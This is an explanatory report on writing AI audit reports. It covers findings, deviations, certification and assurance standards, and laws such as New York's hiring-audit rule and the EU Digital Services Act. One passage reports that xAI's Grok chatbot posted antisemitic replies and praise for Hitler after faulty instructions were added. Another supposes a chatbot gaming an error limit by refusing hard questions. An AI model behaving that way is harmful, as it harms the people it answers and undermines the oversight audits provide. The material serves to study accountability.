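# Reporting findings and deviations in audits of AI systems

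## What an AI audit report is, and what counts as a finding

An AI audit report is a document in which auditors state what they examined in an AI system or the organisation behind it, which requirements they applied, and what they concluded. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and determine how far the organisation being audited (the auditee) fulfils a set of requirements.

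AI has far fewer established tools and measures for auditing than finance, healthcare and software do (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). In a well-known early case from 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Commercial auditors have since taken up the work. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports that the audit firm Eticas has audited more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, including facial recognition, housing-priority scores and chatbots that governments use to answer citizens.

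### Who commissions, writes and reads it

The audit client is whoever asks for an audit, and can also be the auditee, the organisation being audited. A city that audits its own chatbot carries out what ISO calls a first-party, or internal, audit. If the city audits the company that supplies the chatbot, that is a second-party audit, because the city is a customer with an interest in the result. Independent outsiders, such as a certification firm or a regulator, carry out third-party audits.

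Who writes the report affects how far outsiders believe it. Internal auditors can catch faults while developers are still building, but Verma and colleagues note that the public does not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies run them so differently and rarely share the results. External auditors include audit firms, academic researchers, civil society groups and, in the European Union, notified bodies, which member states designate to check high-risk products. Verma and colleagues describe external auditors' reports as objective, which seems too generous when the auditee pays for the audit and can shop around for a friendly auditor. For that reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would require auditors to disclose their financial ties. If an external audit starts only after launch, harm can also spread before the faults are repaired.

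An audit report often exists in two versions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a redacted version or a summary. According to *Auditing large language models* (2023), reports on how a developer runs itself are mainly for the developer's own managers and directors. These reports usually stay private, though law enforcers and companies that build on the developer's models may get selected parts. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) quotes a complaint it received from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley that audit results and model cards, as developers and auditors now release them, do not serve users or affected communities.

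### Model cards, evaluation results and incident reports

A model card is a developer's description of its own model. It typically covers intended uses, performance figures, training data and caveats. A system card does the same for a whole product, which may contain several models. Auditors can use both, mainly as a source of claims to check. But publication is largely voluntary, and developers decide what to include. NTIA compared several such documents from 2023 and found little consistency. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training sources for its LLaMA model, but for LLaMA 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose the size or architecture of GPT-4. When a card omits something, readers have trouble telling whether the developer is hiding it or doesn't know it.

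An evaluation result is a measurement, such as the share of questions a model got right. Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit can include both, and its purpose is to give other people grounds to rely on its conclusions. Those conclusions need more than a measurement. A score of 80% on a test of medical questions can be judged a pass or a failure only once someone states what score the job requires, and a reader would still want to know who ran the test, what access they had, and who paid for it.

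Published evaluations mostly leave out what access and resources the evaluators had and how they were chosen and paid. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored twenty evaluation reports on leading AI models, from developers and outside testers, on how fully they disclosed this kind of context. Each topic received 2 points for thorough coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 if it was missing. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure only disclosure, so some of the work behind the reports may have been excellent, though a reader would have no way to know.

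Incident reports start from something that has already gone wrong. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI switched off its chatbot Grok on the social network X after it had posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI then published a statement with a timeline, the faulty instructions and a list of repairs, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. Readers learn a good deal about sixteen hours of Grok's behaviour but very little about the rest, because xAI was explaining one failure and had no reason to go through the parts that worked. It was also explaining its own failure. An auditor is responsible for everything within the scope of the audit, whether or not anything has gone wrong there.

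### Four things an auditor can examine

The benefits assistant is an invented example, similar to the government chatbots on Eticas's list. It is a chatbot that a public agency runs to answer questions, in English and Spanish, about who is eligible for which benefits. The agency allows at most 5% of the chatbot's answers in each language to be wrong.

An audit can examine the underlying language model before anyone has adapted it to benefits questions. Auditors would look at its training data or try it across many possible uses to find its limits. An audit can also examine the deployed system, which is the chatbot the public uses, including the instructions, documents and software the agency has added to the model. *Auditing large language models* treats these as separate audits and recommends auditing the deployed system continuously, since its behaviour and effects can change over time.

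Auditors can also examine the agency's management system rather than the technology. A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes through which an organisation sets and pursues objectives. The auditors would ask who approves changes to the chatbot, who is responsible when it fails, and whether the people involved follow the procedures.

Finally, an audit can check compliance with a law. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) defines a compliance audit as a check on whether an AI system adheres to relevant laws, regulations and organisational policies. This category doesn't quite fit with the other three, because a law is a standard to audit against rather than a thing to audit. Legal duties can fall on a model's developer, on the running chatbot or on the agency's procedures, so compliance auditors may examine any of them.

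A good result on one of the four is weak evidence about the others, as the case of Grok shows. xAI says its staff test each new model alone and again after connecting it to the bot on X. Late on 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of the bot began adding outdated instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct". The model had not changed. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and reported no effect on other services that used Grok models. An auditor could therefore have correctly given the model a clean finding that week, but it would not have helped anyone reading Grok's replies. A clean finding on the whole bot from June would have been out of date. An audit of xAI's management system probably had the best chance of catching the problem beforehand, since the weak point seems to have been how a code change reached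 the public. xAI said afterwards that it had added pre-release processes.

An agency can also have exemplary procedures for approving changes and still run a chatbot that gives bad answers, and a chatbot that stays well within a 5% error limit can break a privacy law. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system or organisation from one part of it. To guard against a similar mistake in laboratory testing, the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires test reports to state that the results relate only to the items tested. According to European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting*, every test report needs this statement, even if it gives the product's serial number.

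### Criterion, evidence, finding

A criterion is the requirement, threshold or claim against which auditors compare evidence. For the benefits assistant, the main criterion is the 5% limit, and because it applies in each language, good English answers cannot make up for bad Spanish ones. ISO counts an expectation as a requirement even if it is only implied by custom, so a rule that the assistant must not insult claimants can be a criterion even though probably nobody at the agency has written it down. Auditors who rely on an unwritten criterion should write it into the report so that the agency can dispute it.

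Evidence is information that is relevant to a criterion and that someone else could verify. Transcripts of the assistant's answers, the graders' marks for those answers, and the agency's log of changes all qualify. A manager's remark that the Spanish side "seems fine" only gives the auditors something to check.

A finding is the result of comparing the audit evidence with a criterion. It can be that the auditee meets the criterion or that it does not, although in everyday use the word has come to mean a problem, as in "the auditors had six findings". Favourable findings belong in the report because, if auditors list only failures, readers cannot tell what passed from what nobody examined. The auditors then draw their conclusion from all the findings, taking the purpose of the audit into account.

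A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The word comes from certification, where an outside body attests that an organisation meets a standard. If the requirement is a legal one, auditors usually write "non-compliance" instead. Organisations use the word "observation" differently, but it generally means something the auditors think worth mentioning although it breaks no requirement. One certification body proposed defining it as something that could later lead to a nonconformity, as distinct from an "opportunity for improvement", on which the client need not act. European Accreditation replied in *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020) that the labels hardly matter provided that auditors can tell them apart and the certification scheme does not forbid them. Auditors may not, however, record a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement.

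The same certification body had defined a major nonconformity by its effect on the client's objectives. European Accreditation objected that auditors have to establish that the client failed a requirement before they grade how serious the failure is. Suppose nobody at the agency rechecks the assistant's answers when benefit rules change. This is a nonconformity if one of the criteria requires such a recheck, even if every answer so far has been right. Otherwise it is an observation, however much it worries the auditors.

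### Two kinds of deviation

"Deviation" has two meanings in audit work, and a report may need both. A system deviation occurs when the audited system or organisation departs from what someone required or expected of it. xAI used the word this way when it said that an update had caused Grok "to deviate from its intended behavior", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

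A protocol deviation occurs when auditors depart from their own test plan. The term comes from drug trials, where the protocol is the written plan of the study. FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, adopts an international definition of a deviation as "any change, divergence, or departure" from the study design or procedures in the protocol. A deviation is important if it might significantly affect the reliability of the data or the safety and rights of the participants. One example is revealing too early which patients got the real drug. FDA also warns against applying the term too broadly. A signature missing from a staff log needs fixing, but it isn't a protocol deviation if the protocol didn't require it, and counting such errors inflates the total. Laboratories have a comparable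 duty to disclose. PJLA's *Reporting Results* (2024), a laboratory accreditor's guide to ISO/IEC 17025, lists "additions to, deviations, or exclusions from the method" among the contents of a test report.

A skipped blood test in a drug trial is easy to tell apart from a side effect of the drug, but in an AI audit, a problem with the test and a problem with the system can leave the same trace. An empty reply in a transcript may mean that the chatbot failed to answer, which is a finding about the chatbot, or that the auditors' harness (the software and settings used to run the test) timed out, which is a protocol deviation. A protocol deviation makes the test less reliable, and the chatbot's true error rate could be higher or lower than the report suggests. A sentence like "the audit recorded twelve deviations" is useless because it doesn't separate the two, and an auditee could exploit it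 by blaming every bad answer on the testers. The report should list findings and protocol deviations separately and state, for each important deviation, which findings it affects and in which direction it might have pushed them.

### What the report on the benefits assistant has to answer

Residents who depend on the assistant, officials who might switch it off and legislators who pay for it will all want somewhat different things from the auditors. Between them they need answers to these questions:

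- Which rules did the auditors follow, and does any law prescribe what they must report?
- Which version of the assistant did they examine, over what period, and what did they leave out?
- Who chose and paid the auditors, what could they see, and how much confidence does their work justify?
- How many questions did they ask in each language, who judged the answers, and how uncertain are the resulting error rates?
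- Does the assistant stay within the 5% limit in English? Does it in Spanish?
- Where it falls short, what is the cause, and how sure are the auditors of that?
- Who received wrong answers, and what might those answers have cost them?
- Where did the auditors depart from their own plan, and does any finding depend on it?
- What do they conclude overall, and does the agency agree?
- What must the agency change, who will check that the change worked, and when do the findings go out of date?

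## What professional auditing standards require of the report

No single rulebook governs AI audit reports. The benefits agency could hire a certification firm or an accountancy firm, or a government auditor could examine it without being asked, and the three reports would differ greatly. Readers often cannot tell from a report's title which kind it is. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper from an accountancy body and one of the largest audit firms, found that policy texts sometimes use "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably. A report should therefore state near the top which standard the auditors followed, and which edition.

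### Certifying an AI management system

Certification auditors assess their client against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It contains requirements for setting up, running and improving an AI management system, and is meant for any organisation that provides or uses AI. The auditors themselves must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to the certification of all management systems, not only those for AI.

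NABCB, India's accreditation board, vets certification firms with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which reproduces the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under those clauses, the audit report must identify the certifier, the client and the audit team. It must give the audit's criteria, objectives and scope, its dates and places, and the findings with references to the evidence. It must also state whether the management system conforms and is effective. Auditors must report any unresolved issues and any departure from the audit plan, with the reason for it. The report must include a disclaimer that they examined only a sample of the available information.

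Only a certification body can issue this report, and it keeps ownership of the document. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not be the people who did the audit. The auditors may point out opportunities for improvement, but they may not recommend specific solutions or suggest what caused a nonconformity. The client has to work out the cause. These limits protect impartiality, since auditors who prescribe a repair would later have to judge it. They also prevent an auditor from including a guess about why the Spanish answers go wrong, even though the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen enough of the agency's records to make one.

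The report may not contain the whole record. In 2019 European Accreditation answered a question about decision-makers at certifiers who could not always find evidence that a client met the criteria. It pointed to the report's required contents, but added that the information need not all be in one document.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with rules for AI, according to ISO (2025). Most of the additions concern the auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. The team must be able to trace signs of a seriously harmful incident back to the relevant part of the management system. Certifiers may not outsource the audit, and they may not advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data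 protection or risk. Until the end of 2027 at the latest, audits of information-security systems can count towards the experience that a team leader needs, presumably because so few people had audited AI management systems when the standard came out.

Before the audit, the certifier must also ask what the client intends to withhold as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do an adequate job without this material, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. The report must disclose any remote auditing. Between full audits, certifiers return at least once a year for a surveillance audit. The report on each surveillance audit must cover what became of earlier nonconformities and give the current version of the "statement of applicability", the client's list of the controls it applies.

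### Why a certificate is not evidence of good performance

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 likewise bars clients from implying that the certifier has approved a product. The agency could advertise its AI management system as certified, but not its chatbot.

The restriction makes sense because the auditors' basic methods are interviews, observation and the review of documents and records, and nothing requires them to ask the chatbot any questions. ISO/IEC 42006 does require them to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives of its management system, so they would have to check the 5% limit if the agency had made it one of those objectives. They would probably do so by reading the agency's own error statistics, though, and they would have no limit to check if the agency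 had never set one.

A certifier can also grant a certificate while minor nonconformities are open, provided it has accepted the client's plan for correcting them. A certificate does not show whether the client obeys the law. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit".

A certifier must confirm the status and scope of a certificate to anyone who asks, but it must keep everything else confidential unless it has told the client it will publish it. A resident could normally find out that the agency holds a certificate and which activities it covers, but not what the auditors found.

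An agency doesn't need a certifier to audit its own staff or the company that supplies its model. ISO 19011, whose fourth edition appeared in May 2026, is guidance written mainly for such internal and supplier audits. Anyone may adapt it, so citing it in a report is a weaker commitment than having to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1. The *Audit report* entry in the IEC's catalogue of document types gives a similar minimum: objectives, scope and period, client, team, dates and places, criteria, findings and conclusions. The entry makes a summary of the audit process, including its uncertainty and any obstacles, optional, but auditors of an AI system should treat it as compulsory, because an error rate from a sample of questions means little without its uncertainty.

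### Assurance engagements under ISAE 3000

Accountants carry out assurance engagements, in which a practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion meant to make other people more confident in a piece of information. The international standard for such work outside financial accounts is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants hosts an updated text, *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022), so the edition matters here too.

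ISAE 3000 distinguishes five parties. The agency is the responsible party, because it runs the chatbot. Whoever works out the error rate is the measurer. Whoever commissions the engagement is the engaging party, and the practitioner carries it out. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report, such as legislators and residents. One organisation can have several roles. For example, the agency might well measure its own error rate and hire the practitioner.

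Readers need to know who took the measurements. In an attestation engagement, the agency produces its own figure, and the practitioner concludes whether it is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change a reader's decision. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the subject directly. ISAE 3000 deals mainly with attestation and lets practitioners adapt it for direct engagements. AI auditors who run their own tests are doing something closer to a direct engagement, so they have more to adapt.

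Before accepting the engagement, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The intended users must also have access to them. The 5% limit probably isn't suitable as it stands. It is not reliable because, without a definition of a wrong answer, two graders could mark the same transcript differently. It is incomplete if the chatbot can stay under 5% by refusing every hard question, and it is not neutral if the agency picks the questions. The agency would have to write down what counts as wrong, how to treat refusals and how to choose the questions, and make these rules available to the intended users.

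ACCA and EY warn that words like "fairness" and "trustworthiness" are ambiguous unless specified further, and that vague criteria can make it difficult to provide assurance. A practitioner who cannot get suitable criteria must decline the engagement unless the law requires it, in which case the report must not cite ISAE 3000.

The report needs at least fifteen elements, which ICAEW's *Elements of an assurance report* (2018), a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains one by one. Five are formalities: a title that identifies an independent assurance report, an addressee, a signature, a date and a location. The other ten cover:

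- the level of assurance, and the information to which it applies;
- the criteria, with a warning if they serve a special purpose and may not suit another;
- any significant limitations inherent in the measurement;
- who is responsible for what;
- three declarations, that the practitioner followed ISAE 3000, that the firm has adequate quality control, and that the practitioner meets independence and ethics rules;
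- a summary of the work;
- the conclusion.

The practitioner must keep the conclusion clearly separate from findings and recommendations, so that nobody mistakes a suggestion for a reservation.

Practitioners need not be accountants, but their firm's quality control and ethical rules must be at least as demanding as those of the accountancy profession. The person in charge needs extensive training in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject. A group of machine-learning researchers would probably struggle to meet the requirements for quality control and ethics, and many accountancy firms would probably struggle to meet the one for subject knowledge. Firms can bring in outside experts but remain fully responsible for the conclusion.

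ISAE 3000 has no rules specific to AI. A report could contain all fifteen elements and still omit the model version or the test settings if the practitioner did not think the summary of work needed them. The standard also does not require anyone to publish the report. ICAEW notes that practitioners may restrict use of the report to the client and disclaim liability to anyone else.

German accountants have written their own AI standard, PS 861. As ACCA and EY describe it, the auditor examines management's description of an AI system, including how the system meets criteria for ethics, law, traceability, security and performance. ACCA and EY also suggest that practitioners could use ISAE 3000 to assess a management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The agency would then receive an opinion instead of the certificate a certifier would give, but residents would still learn little about the chatbot's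 answers.

### Government auditors, internal auditors and the ICO

A government auditor in the United States would most likely use *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the "Yellow Book". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes the standards, and auditors of state and local programmes use them too. The 2024 revision applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A performance audit examines how well a public programme works, and can cover a benefits chatbot.

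GAO's *Chapter 9* requires auditors to report their objectives, scope, methods, findings, conclusions and any recommendations, along with the views of the responsible officials. Auditors must also state that they followed the standards and that their evidence gives a "reasonable basis" for what they found. Deschutes County's *GAGAS Chapter 9 Reporting Standards for Performance Auditing* (2024) reproduces this wording. The report gives no graded level of assurance and doesn't need an overall pass or fail, because its conclusions answer the audit's objectives.

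The chapter also covers what auditors must do if they discover after publication that their evidence was insufficient. This could easily happen in an AI audit. If the auditors of the benefits assistant learned a month later that their harness had been cutting off long questions in Spanish, they would have to warn readers not to rely on the affected findings. But the Yellow Book doesn't supply criteria for AI, so the auditors must find some, such as the agency's own 5% limit, and defend the choice.

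Internal auditors follow the Global Internal Audit Standards, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) updated in 2024. The final report on an assurance engagement must include the objectives, the scope and any limits on it, the findings in order of importance, and a conclusion on how well governance, risk management and controls work in the area under review. The IIA's *Audit Report Writing Toolkit* quotes an older rule that communications must be "accurate, objective, clear, concise, constructive, complete, and timely", and the 2024 standards keep those qualities. The toolkit also suggests writing different versions for different audiences. In practice the audience is management and the board, and the standards give residents no right to see any version.

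Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a detailed report template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, for the audits it carries out itself, either by agreement or under its legal powers. The template begins with the background and scope, then describes the system and how personal data move through it. Detailed findings follow for each area. A table lists the control the ICO expected, the nonconformity, the recommendation and a priority rating. The sample entries concern the control of new versions and changes, the apparent weak point in the Grok failure. ICO auditors recommend remedies, which certification auditors are not allowed to do.

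The four priorities run from urgent to low. An urgent recommendation addresses "clear and immediate risks" to the organisation's ability to comply with data protection law. The definition does not mention harm to people, so a chatbot that tells eligible claimants they are ineligible might not prompt an urgent recommendation if it handles their data lawfully. The closing disclaimer limits the report to matters that came to the auditors' attention and reserves it for the audited organisation's use. It also warns against comparing the report with other ICO reports. The warning is fair because the ICO tailors the scope to each organisation, but it means nobody can use these reports to rank two agencies.

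| Rules | Object | Criteria | Form of conclusion | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 and the client's own procedures | Statement on conformity and effectiveness, leading to a decision on the certificate | Client and certifier; the public can learn of the certificate |
| ISO 19011 | Management system of the organisation or its supplier | Standards, laws, contracts or internal policies | Conclusion that takes the audit's purpose into account | Managers or the customer |
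| ISAE 3000 | Information about almost any subject | Any suitable criteria that readers can obtain | Formal conclusion at a stated level of assurance | Intended users, sometimes only the client |
| Yellow Book performance audit | Public programme | Whatever fits the audit's objectives | Findings, conclusions and recommendations, with officials' views | Legislators, officials and the public |
| IIA standards | Governance, risk management and controls | Internal policies, laws and agreed measures | Conclusion on how well the controls work | Management and the board |
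| ICO template | Use of personal data in an AI system | Data protection law and the ICO's expected controls | Recommendations with priority ratings | The audited organisation |

An ISAE 3000 engagement or a performance audit can directly address the benefits assistant's 5% limit. An ISAE 3000 engagement suits readers who want an opinion on a published figure, while a performance audit suits those who also want to know what the agency should change. Neither set of standards explains how to test a chatbot, so the auditors would have to find testing norms elsewhere.

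### Who should write the norms for AI

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, distinguish standards that define what AI systems or their vendors must do from standards that define how auditors must work. An argument against fixing one kind in advance may not apply to the other.

ACCA and EY want policymakers to endorse recognised standards that are as consistent as possible between countries. Readers could then compare results, and companies would pay for fewer assessments. New York City, Colorado and Illinois have rules on assessing bias in hiring software, but the requirements differ, so a vendor of one product may need several assessments whose results can't be compared. A fixed standard also makes it harder for an auditee to negotiate an easier criterion.

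Manheim and colleagues think fixed standards go out of date too quickly. They note that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to handle and produce images. An audit standard that suited the first version would have been badly inadequate for the last. Fixed tests can also leak. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Manheim and colleagues argue that such access can invalidate a benchmark even if the company never trains on the material. ACCA and EY concede that AI may advance faster than technical standards for measuring it.

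This objection counts strongly against fixed tests and thresholds but only weakly against fixed reporting rules. ISAE 3000 predates large language models, yet its requirements to identify the criteria and summarise the work still make sense in an audit of a chatbot.

Manheim and colleagues propose a standing AI audit standards board that would keep revising the norms, with developers, regulators and people harmed by AI taking part. They cite aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and accounting as models. The board would have auditors examine how a company develops and monitors its systems, and how seriously its staff take safety, as well as the finished model. Some of their proposals would change the report itself. Auditors would disclose failures even if the company had repaired them during the audit, because omitting them would hide how the company came to build an unsafe system. Confidentiality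 agreements would be public, so that readers know what the auditors may be unable to disclose. In certification, by contrast, a client can correct a major nonconformity and receive its certificate without ever having to tell the public.

A board would be vulnerable to capture, since developers have much of the expertise and the most money at stake. Manheim and colleagues want industry to have an active role, but they cite regulatory capture in pharmaceuticals as a warning. Frequent revision would also make results harder to compare. If the board tightened the definition of a wrong answer in June, the agency's error rates for May and July would measure different things.

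The proposed board also differs less from fixed standards than it may seem, because standing bodies already maintain those standards. The IAASB is a standing board overseen by the Public Interest Oversight Board, and ISO and IEC have a standing committee on AI. The proposed board would mainly add seats for affected people and possibly faster revisions, as ISO 19011 went eight years between its last two editions.

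Writing better norms does not ensure that auditors follow them. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for companies' accounts, although Manheim and colleagues credit it with requiring auditors to report misrepresentation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, polices the auditors of listed companies. It registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. A similar overseer for AI could catch auditors who are lenient with a paying client, which neither a fixed standard nor a standards board could do alone.

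Certification already has a milder form of oversight, in which accreditation bodies such as NABCB vet certifiers. NABCB's assessors mark compliance clause by clause. But a consultancy or research group that tests chatbots without issuing certificates falls outside that system. Extending oversight to these groups would probably require a new law. It would also require inspectors who understand AI, and they could earn more at the companies being audited. The inspectors would need settled norms to inspect against; otherwise they would probably fall back on checking paperwork, which large firms can produce more easily than small ones.

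It therefore seems sensible to settle the disclosure rules first, since the existing ones have remained useful over time, and to leave test methods and thresholds to a body that can revise them often. An overseer would be more useful later, once there are enough audits to inspect and some agreement on what makes an audit good.

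## Laws that prescribe an audit report

Professional standards specify how auditors should report, but they rarely require anyone to hire an auditor. A few laws do. Other laws regulate auditors without requiring an audit, or let companies assess themselves, and these kinds of law are easy to confuse.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Who sees the result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers using certain automated hiring tools | The public sees a summary | July 2023 |
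| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Regulators see the full report, the public a redacted one | First reports public in late 2024 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The largest AI developers | The public and the state see a redacted report | January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody, but it regulates auditors who check compliance with state law | The auditee | January 2029 |
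| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, most of whom assess themselves | Mainly the authorities; the public sees a declaration | August 2026 in the original text, with a delay proposed |

### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless it has been "subject to a bias audit within one year", as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) quotes the law. The employer must also publish information about the audit. It must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them, according to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021).

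The audit centres on the impact ratio, which the city's rules define as the selection rate for one category of people divided by the selection rate for the most selected category. If a tool recommends 200 of 500 white applicants and 120 of 400 Black applicants for interview, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores rather than recommendations, the auditor uses the share of each category that scored above the median instead of the selection rate.

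Small groups can distort this calculation. If the same tool also assessed ten Pacific Islander applicants and recommended six of them, the auditor would compare every other group's rate with their 60%. The ratio for Black applicants would drop to 0.50, although their treatment had not changed. But the ten make up only 1.1% of the data, and the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), allows auditors to leave out any category below 2%. An auditor can therefore report either 0.50 or 0.75 and comply with the rules.

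The employer must post these items on its website:

- the date of the latest audit, and the date on which the employer began using the tool;
- the source of the data, with an explanation of them;
- the number of people whom the tool assessed but whose category is unknown;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two;
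- for any category left out, the auditor's justification, the number of applicants and their rate;
- if the auditor used test data, the reason for not using historical data, and a description of how the auditor obtained the test data.

The summary includes the excluded group's figures, so a reader can add them back and recalculate. The number of unknowns also matters because a ratio means little if half the applicants never stated their race.

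The rules leave most other things to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists among these how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, and they don't set a pass mark. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that a disparity triggers no duty under Local Law 144. An employer whose tool scores 0.50 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though using it may break other laws against discrimination.

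### Who complied in New York

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and an employer can conclude that its recruiters still make the real decisions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months.

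For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The study can't show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether the roughly 95% with no report are breaking it, use no such tool, or have decided that their tool doesn't count. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse figures may have found a reason not to publish.

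The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. Those 17 are not proven violations, so they don't give a citywide rate of non-compliance.

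The city had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The same gap stopped the student investigators. A law could narrow it with little effort by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, why not. An inspector could then catch a false statement.

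### The Digital Services Act's three opinions

The most detailed statutory template for an audit report now in force comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. The Act is not mainly about AI, but much of what the auditors examine is algorithmic, such as the systems that recommend or remove posts. Article 37 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they reach at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each company must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with its duties under the Act and any codes of conduct it has joined.

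The report must identify the company, the auditors and the period, and include a declaration of the auditors' interests. It must describe what they examined and how, their main findings and which third parties they consulted. It must give an opinion on compliance, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditors must recommend specific measures and a timetable. If they could not audit something, they must explain why.

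A delegated regulation, in which the Commission fills in the details of the law, adds a template for the audit report. The auditors reach a separate conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditors suggest improvements that don't affect the conclusion, or have remarks about the benchmarks the company supplied for judging its own compliance. "Negative" means it did not comply. For each duty, the auditors fill in the criteria, the threshold for what counts as material, the tests and their results, and the evidence. They also report any changes they made to their procedures during the audit. Few other laws require auditors to disclose these protocol deviations.

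The overall opinion is much less informative than the separate conclusions, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that failed one duty out of forty gets the same grade as one that failed thirty. Anyone comparing two platforms has to read the conclusions duty by duty and check whether the companies supplied similar benchmarks.

If the audit opinion is not "positive", the company must adopt an implementation report within one month of receiving the recommendations. In that report, the company must set out what it will do about each recommendation. It may refuse one, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. The company must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or sensitive passages from the public versions, but regulators get the complete text.

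Platforms published the first round of audit reports in November 2024. Several platforms received negative conclusions on some of their duties, which is mildly reassuring because platforms choose and pay their auditors. In some cases, though, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers got no answer on the duties that most worried the regulator. The auditors had legal reasons for caution, and they disclosed the omission as Article 37 requires.

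### Illinois and "material deviations"

Illinois is the third American state to regulate the safety of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. They apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

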